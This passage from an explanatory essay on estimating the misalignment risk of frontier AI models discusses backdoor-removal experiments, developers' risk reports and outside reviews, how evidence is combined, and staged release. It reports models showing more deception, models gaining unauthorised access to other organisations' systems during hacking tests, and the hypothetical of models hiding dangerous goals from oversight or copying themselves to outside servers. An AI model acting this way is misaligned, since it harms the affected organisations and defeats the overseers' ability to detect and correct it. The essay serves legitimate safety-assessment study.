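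In another experiment, Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden fault that a particular trigger sets off. Training on 128 to 256 examples removed it if the trainer knew the trigger. General safety training that didn't use the trigger failed to remove it at four of five model sizes. A dangerous disposition that nobody knows about is more like a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, and it would not appear in a trend fitted to known problems.

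Canale makes no claim about current frontier models. The exponents describe how much work it takes to fix a problem, not how likely a finished model is to have it. To turn such a trend into a safety probability, a developer would also need to know how much of that work it had done and how often problems remained afterwards.

### A successor that fell short

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

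If the Journal's account is right, alignment got worse in some ways from one model to the next, and the company's tests caught it. The new model's name suggests a small step from GPT-6 Astra, so someone relying on continuity alone would have had little reason to expect this. But version numbers are a poor measure of how much a developer has changed a model. Falling short of a company standard is also much less serious than having a dangerous goal.

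A list of released predecessors leaves out some of the worst results, because developers try not to release models that fail their tests. Suppose the developer with ten clean models had also shelved one. Counting it as a failure would raise the next model's risk under Laplace's rule from 1 in 12 to 2 in 13, or about 15%. Whether to count it depends on which event the probability is about. An estimate of how often training goes wrong has to include the shelved model, but an estimate of how often released models cause harm can reasonably leave it out, because release depends on passing the tests.

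### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel describes a general problem with this kind of reasoning in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. Scientists test chemicals on rats because they can't deliberately give people cancer. To apply the results to people, they have to know that rats and people are alike in the relevant ways. But if learning this required already knowing how the chemical affects people, the rat tests would be unnecessary. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

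Extrapolating from earlier AI models to a new one depends on whether the new model resembles them in the respects that matter for dangerous goals, most obviously in whether it has such goals. A developer who could establish that directly wouldn't need evidence from the earlier models. Without a direct way to establish it, the developer may not know enough to call the models similar. Finding a value for *s* involves the same difficulty.

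Steel replies that partial knowledge can be enough. In a method Steel calls comparative process tracing, scientists first work out the steps of the mechanism in the animal, then compare animals and people only at the steps where the two are likely to differ. They can often shorten the comparison further by looking at a late step, because any earlier difference that affects the outcome should show up there.

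One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that grows on peanuts and maize. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly affects mice, so scientists needed to know which animal was the better guide to people. The liver turns aflatoxin into a substance that damages DNA, and mice neutralise that substance far more effectively than rats do. Human livers are more like rat livers in this respect, which is a good reason to trust the results from rats. Scientists could learn about this similarity from human tissue, without giving anyone cancer.

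Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview had a similar structure. Anthropic tested abilities that were likely to have changed and would affect the argument, such as keeping secrets and reasoning without writing anything down, instead of assuming the new model matched earlier ones in every way. It found that the model was better than its predecessors at some covert skills, and reduced its confidence accordingly. This is a sensible way to use Steel's reply, and it requires much less than full knowledge of the new model's goals.

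But developers don't yet understand how training produces goals well enough to list the steps at which two models might differ. The shortcut of looking at a late step is also less reliable for AI than for poisons. A liver processes a poison the same way whether or not a scientist is measuring it, but the late step for AI would be the model's behaviour, and a model with a dangerous goal might behave like a safe one until it had a good opportunity to pursue that goal.

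Steel's method is therefore most useful for faults that a model has no reason or ability to hide. If a new model mishandles passwords as often as the last one, a few weeks of ordinary use should reveal it, and the old model's record can suggest how often to expect it. To extend the argument to hidden goals, a developer needs a measurement that would give a different result if the new model were hiding one. Earlier models can help calibrate this measurement, but only if the developer knows which of them, if any, had hidden goals.

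## Combining the evidence into one probability

Evidence from earlier models, from knowledge of the training and from tests of the finished model each leaves considerable doubt about a first model, so developers use all three together. Anthropic did so in its August 2026 risk report, which covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 as they stood on 15 July. Model 2 was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, and Anthropic had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic divided the possible harm into parts, judged each part in words and combined the judgements into one rating.

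### A sum of expected harms

Anthropic's argument adds up the risk from different sources, so the total is low only if every part is low. One part is the risk from misalignment that somebody deliberately engineered, and the rest is from misalignment that emerges by accident. Anthropic considers eight routes by which accidental misalignment could lead to catastrophe, such as undermining safety research, and separately claims that considering these eight is enough.

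Anthropic then divides the harm along the eight routes by type of misalignment. Known misalignment is what people have already observed. Unknown severe misalignment can be pervasive, which means that it affects the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, which means that only particular situations bring it out. For each type, the expected harm is roughly:

P(misalignment is present) × harm if nobody stops it × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

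| Type of misalignment | Is it present? | Harm if nobody stops it | Would safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Yes | "Low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "Very unlikely" | No separate claim | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm "low", counting presence and harm together | | "Likely" |

The rows show low risk for different reasons. Known misalignment is certainly present, so Anthropic has to argue that it is mild. For unknown severe pervasive misalignment, Anthropic doesn't argue that the harm would be small and has only moderate confidence in its safeguards. Its case for low risk therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. For example, if safeguards would prevent a catastrophe 60% of the time, a 1% chance of such misalignment leaves a 0.4% chance of catastrophe,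 and a 5% chance leaves 2%.

### Four supports for "very unlikely"

Anthropic bases this claim on four pieces of evidence. From experience with its earlier models, which is the continuity argument again, it considers unknown severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" in the new ones. From its experiments with deliberately misaligned models, whose misbehaviour was easy to notice, it considers such misalignment "somewhat unlikely", though it was less sure of this after an incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI platform Hugging Face. The other two are the verdicts already mentioned, "somewhat unlikely" from the training process and "unlikely" from the alignment assessment.

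"Very unlikely" is stronger than any of those four verdicts. That can be correct, because separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion reinforce one another. But each verdict is a probability someone reached after seeing some evidence, and an assessor can't combine these probabilities without knowing what each one was before that evidence.

Suppose "unlikely" means 10%, "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and the assessor reached each of the four verdicts using independent evidence. If the starting point was 50% each time, the verdicts together give a probability of about 0.2%. If it was 30%, the two "somewhat unlikely" verdicts reflect no change, and the four together give 2.8%. Anthropic doesn't state its starting points, so a reader can't tell how much the evidence changed its estimates.

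The evidence also overlaps, because much of it depends on the first claim in Anthropic's argument. This claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company relies on. A clean record for earlier models, or a clean assessment of the new one, is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden a serious fault. The experiments depend on the claim too, since they show that people notice misalignment in models that display it openly. The argument from training depends on it less, since staff can read the training tasks, but that argument also relies on Anthropic's expectation that a misaligned model would show some sign of it during training.

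The first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It also lists the possibilities that abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, and that models recognize tests more often than it thinks. Any of these could weaken several supports at once.

### From "very low" to "low"

The overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low" in this report. Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

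Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August it found the fourth in transcripts that the search had left out. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. The four cases do not include an incident with Mythos 5 that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing. Anthropic said in September that it still planned to assess that incident.

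The fourth case dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic and METR assessed that model's risk early in the year, its record already contained a serious incident that neither knew about. People had not looked at the right transcripts, so the incident could go unnoticed without any covert ability on the model's part. An assessor who relies on a predecessor's clean record should allow for ordinary oversights like this one as well as deliberate concealment.

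The incidents mainly concern known misalignment, and how far they show misalignment is debatable because the models had been given a false description of their situation. They are weaker evidence about unknown misalignment. Anthropic could therefore raise its overall rating and still consider unknown severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely. The change from "very low" to "low" does not by itself show which part of the total risk increased.

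METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but did not alter its conclusions.

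A reviewer working on these terms can find gaps in the reasoning but can't discover test errors that the report doesn't mention. An assessor should therefore not count agreement between the developer and such a reviewer as two independent findings. METR had much more access when it assessed a different risk, that AI might speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive unpublished data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already.

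### One premise behind four results

An example with invented figures shows how much a shared premise can matter. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, then gets four clean results, one from each kind of evidence. Each clean result would be certain if the model were safe and would have a one-in-three chance if it were dangerous.

If the results are independent, a dangerous model would produce all four with probability (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81. The prior odds of danger are 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 1 to 729, and the risk falls to about 0.14%.

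Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model could pass all four regardless, because it can hide the fault. The probability that a dangerous model produces four clean results becomes:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/81 = 1/9

The posterior odds are then 1 to 81, so the risk falls only to about 1.2%, nearly nine times the earlier figure. Two independent results would have given the same odds, so the other two add nothing because of the shared premise.

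| Chance that a dangerous model could pass regardless | Risk after four clean results | Risk after any number of clean results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.14% | approaches 0% |
| 1% | 0.25% | at least 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.2% | at least 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | at least 5.3% |

More evidence of the same kind soon stops helping. In the 10% row, the assessor could collect a thousand further clean results and the risk would still be 1.1%. To bring it below one in a thousand, they would need to be more than 99% sure that a dangerous model couldn't hide the fault. Evidence for that has to come from somewhere else, such as experiments in which auditors search for faults that other researchers have planted. (The chance of an unsound argument sets a floor in the same way.)

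Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, follows Anthropic in using "reliability of the assessment" for the probability that an assessment would catch a misaligned model. In the example, a single clean result has a reliability of two thirds. The four together have a reliability of about 99% if they are independent and 89% if they share the premise. A misaligned model would therefore escape detection about one time in 81 if the results are independent, and one time in nine if they share the premise. An assessor can easily overlook this difference because both percentages sound high.

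Clean results also change which dangerous models are likely to remain. Before the tests, a dangerous model had a 10% chance of being able to hide its fault. After four clean results, that chance is 90%, because the tests would have caught most of the dangerous models that can't hide. This affects the other factors in the sum of harms. Suppose safeguards fail against 10% of dangerous models that can't hide and 80% of those that can. They then fail against 17% of all dangerous models, but 73% of those that pass all four tests. The risk of harm is therefore the 1.2% chance that the model is dangerous multiplied by 73%, or about 0.9%. An assessor who used 17% instead would put the risk at about 0.2%.

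Anthropic partly allows for this by saying that it expects safeguards to work less well against unknown pervasive misalignment than against the other types. But a reader who multiplies separate judgements can still get an overall probability several times too low, even if each judgement is reasonable.

### Stating the result

Suppose the assessor settles on 1.2%. They could publish that figure, a range around it, a word such as "low", or a claim with a list of doubts.

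Of the ways to state the probability, a point value commits the assessor to the most. For a finished model, it has to be a credence, unless the assessor means a hypothetical frequency and describes the imagined series of models. A point value is useful to others, such as a regulator who can multiply it by a loss or compare it with a limit. But the number alone doesn't show how much it depends on the prior.

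A range can show how much the answer depends on an assumption. For example, if the assessor varies the chance of hiding from 1% to 50%, the risk rises from 0.25% to 5.3%. A range can also express an imprecise credence, if the assessor declines to choose a single probability within it. A confidence interval can describe uncertainty about the rate of harmful outputs in ordinary use, but not about whether the finished model has a dangerous goal, because that question involves no rate to estimate.

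Verbal grades don't commit the assessor to any particular interpretation. Anthropic applies "low" to expected harm, which combines a probability with a severity, and "unlikely" to the presence of a fault, which is closer to a plain probability. A grade can also change after a small increase in risk but stay the same after a larger one. If the line between "very low" and "low" were at 1%, an increase from 0.9% to 1.1% would cross it, but an increase from 1.1% to 5% would not.

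Anthropic (2026) called Mythos 5's alignment risk "low" in the summary of the model's system card, then corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match a later section. Seven weeks later, the risk report rated it "low". The June correction fixed an inconsistency, while the August change reflected a new judgement, but a reader couldn't tell this from the ratings alone.

Words also make it hard to show that an assessor was wrong. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can form their own views without having to trust the investigators' judgement. This evidence would help with numerical claims too, since a precise figure is no easier to check than a claim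 in words if its inputs are secret.

### A claim with its doubts attached

Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, lets an assessor state a claim together with the reasons for doubting it. Barrett and colleagues applied it to a template for arguing that an AI system can't give dangerous help to hackers. Assessors using the method check whether the argument is logically sound before they assign any probabilities. If a premise is missing, high confidence in the other premises can't make up for it.

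They then look for "defeaters", which are facts or possibilities that would undermine some part of the argument. Until somebody investigates and refutes a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the conclusion. This is stricter than lowering a probability by a few points. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving the search to people whose job is to find flaws, first inside the company and then outside it. They compare this to a trial, in which the defence and the prosecution are biased in opposite directions.

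Some doubts will remain. Bloomfield and Rushby classify them as doubts about the logic, the evidence, or whether a valid step is sound in its context. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding doubts about the outside world, which a developer doesn't control. Someone has to assess and explicitly accept the risk from each remaining doubt. With frontier AI, this can become circular. A developer may rely on noticing unforeseen kinds of attack after release, but the risk of missing them is hard to estimate because nobody has foreseen them.

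Assurance 2.0 also allows a probability for the whole argument. Barrett and colleagues tried this on one fragment, the claim that a company would take its model offline within seven days of a new type of AI-enabled attack. The claim allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. Together with the assumptions linking them to the evidence, these make seven components, all of which have to hold. There are two ways to combine the confidence in them:

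product: P(all hold) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₇

sum of doubts: P(all hold) ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *p*₇)]

Multiplying the confidence levels for each component assumes that the components are independent. Subtracting the total doubt from 100% gives a lower limit that holds however the components are related. With Barrett and colleagues' first illustrative figures, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence, the product was about 20% and the lower limit was below zero. With either method, an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each component to be 95% confident in this one fragment of a safety case, and a complete case has many more components.

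The fragment fails if any component fails, so it is more likely to hold if the components tend to fail together, perhaps because the same team and budget support all of them. Seven components that each have a 99.3% chance of holding give 95% overall if they are independent, but 99.3% if they always hold or fail together. Dependence has the opposite effect on the four clean results, which are meant to back one another up, so a common weakness makes them less reassuring. An assessor therefore has to know how the parts of an argument fit together before deciding whether assuming independence is cautious or optimistic.

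A more thorough argument can also score lower. Adding any component that is less than certain reduces the total, even if the assessor has only written down an assumption that was already implicit. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual adjustments for this, but they recommend using the probabilities mainly for less critical systems and treating absolute values with caution.

The numbers in Assurance 2.0 are credences that someone has to supply. Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts who revise their estimates after seeing one another's reasons. This produced a 19% probability that an AI system schemes and gets past attempts to bring out its abilities through extra training, with a standard deviation of five percentage points across ten runs. This consistency makes the estimate reproducible, but all ten runs used the same models and so share any mistakes those models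 make.

Stating a claim along with its doubts is probably the most useful of these ways to state a result, because a reader who disagrees can see which doubt to pursue.

### Scenario estimates and Bayesian networks

To put a number on the harm itself, developers have to model how a fault or misuse would lead to damage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to compare two ways of doing this, mainly for AI-assisted attacks and some forms of loss of control.

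*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one approach, in which analysts break a scenario, such as a particular kind of cyberattack, into a chain of events. They estimate how often someone would start it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage would follow. They base these figures on historical data, and experts judge how much an AI system would raise each one. A computer then samples from the experts' estimates many times to produce a range for the annual damage.

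The other approach uses a Bayesian network, a type of diagram Judea Pearl used to show causes and effects. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using these networks to judge whether a system is close to a limit that should trigger action. The shared-premise example is a small network in which two factors, whether the model is dangerous and whether it can hide a fault, each affect all four results. A change in the probability that the model can hide a fault therefore changes the probabilities of all four results.

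Much of the dispute is about dependence between parameters. Most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But describing the dependence takes a lot of information. Five parameters form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten parameters form 45. In a network, a yes-or-no variable that depends on ten other yes-or-no variables needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of their values, and there is hardly any data for estimating these probabilities.

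Scenario estimates can include dependence too. An analyst could split the example into one scenario where the model can hide and one where it can't, and would get the same 1.2%. But people have to draw the connection when they build a network, while someone who estimates a chain step by step can easily forget it and get 0.14%. Standard networks, however, can't contain loops, such as attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

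Scenario estimates also tend to be incomplete, because analysts can model only some of the possible scenarios and may favour kinds that have happened before. The total is therefore often better read as a lower limit on the risk. That can be good enough for deciding which safeguard to improve first, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe, which requires an upper limit.

The workshop's participants expected the field to need several models. If models with different assumptions agree, that is some reason for confidence, and if they disagree, people learn which assumptions matter. Weather forecasters also weight each model by how well it has predicted past weather, but nobody can do this for AI catastrophes because there are no outcomes to compare with the predictions. Models can also agree because they all share a premise, such as that people would notice a serious fault.

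Either approach produces a credence, even when many of its inputs are frequencies. For example, an analyst might multiply an accurate count of past cyberattacks by an expert's guess about how much AI helps the attackers. The count makes the result better informed, but the result is still a credence because it depends on the guess.

### Building a record through limited release

A first model starts to build its own record as soon as people use it. After a million tasks, a developer can report how often the model broke a rule or damaged a file as an ordinary frequency. The rocket regulators' rule similarly begins to include a vehicle's own results in the estimate after two flights. A developer can release an AI model to a few users first and expand access only if nothing goes wrong.

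Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini worked out when this is sound in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2022). They wrote about self-driving cars, which nobody can test for enough miles before release to show that they are as safe as a good human driver. In their approach, a developer at first needs only enough confidence to run a few cars for a short time. If those cars have no accidents, their record supports a somewhat longer stage.

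The reasoning uses conservative Bayesian inference, so the assessor has to defend only a limited prior belief. In a simplified version, suppose the assessor has confidence *c* that the system will never cause an accident, and that otherwise it has some unknown chance *q* of causing one on each task. After *n* tasks without an accident, the probability of at least one in the next *m* tasks is:

(1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ[1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ] / [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

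The assessor doesn't know *q*, and so uses the value that makes this probability highest. With *c* at 90%, the results are:

| Next stage compared with the record so far | Worst-case chance of an accident in it |
| --- | --- |
| One tenth as long | 0.4% |
| Equally long | 2.6% |
| Ten times as long | 7.3% |

For any reasonably long record, these figures depend on the ratio of the next stage to the record so far, and hardly at all on the length of either. A developer with 1,000 clean tasks can justify 100 more about as well as one with a million can justify another 100,000, which is why a release can grow in steps. The figures also depend on the 90%, which the developer has to get from the kinds of evidence gathered before release, since a clean record can add to that confidence but can't replace it.

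The calculation also assumes that later tasks resemble earlier ones. A self-driving car that has driven only on dry roads has no record in snow. An AI model's early users may be the developer's staff or trusted customers, and later users may include people who try to misuse it. If the developer also gives the model longer tasks or wider access, part of the record no longer applies.

A short trial gives little evidence about rare harms because it is unlikely to include one. Suppose a dangerous model causes serious harm once in 10 million tasks, and the assessor initially assigns a 10% probability to the model being dangerous. A million tasks without serious harm would lower this only to about 9.1%. If the developer then released the model for a billion tasks, a dangerous model would almost certainly cause serious harm.

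A trial may also look clean after harm has begun, because the harm can take a long time to show. If a model plants a flaw in software and nobody exploits it for a year, two months without an accident show very little about that risk. Even the Opus 4.6 incident, which left a transcript, went unnoticed for about seven months. A developer could wait longer between stages, but the model's successors may arrive first.

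A small trial gives less protection against irreversible harms. If one of ten self-driving cars crashes, the company can stop the other nine and fix the design before building thousands more. But if a model copies itself to an outside server during a trial with ten users, the developer may be unable to undo it, and the small number of users may not limit the damage.

A trial with few users isn't necessarily small, either. Developers often use a new model internally first, and their own staff may give it more access to important systems than any customer would. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely compared with harm from internal use. To keep the first stage small, a developer would have to limit what the model can reach as well as how many people use it.
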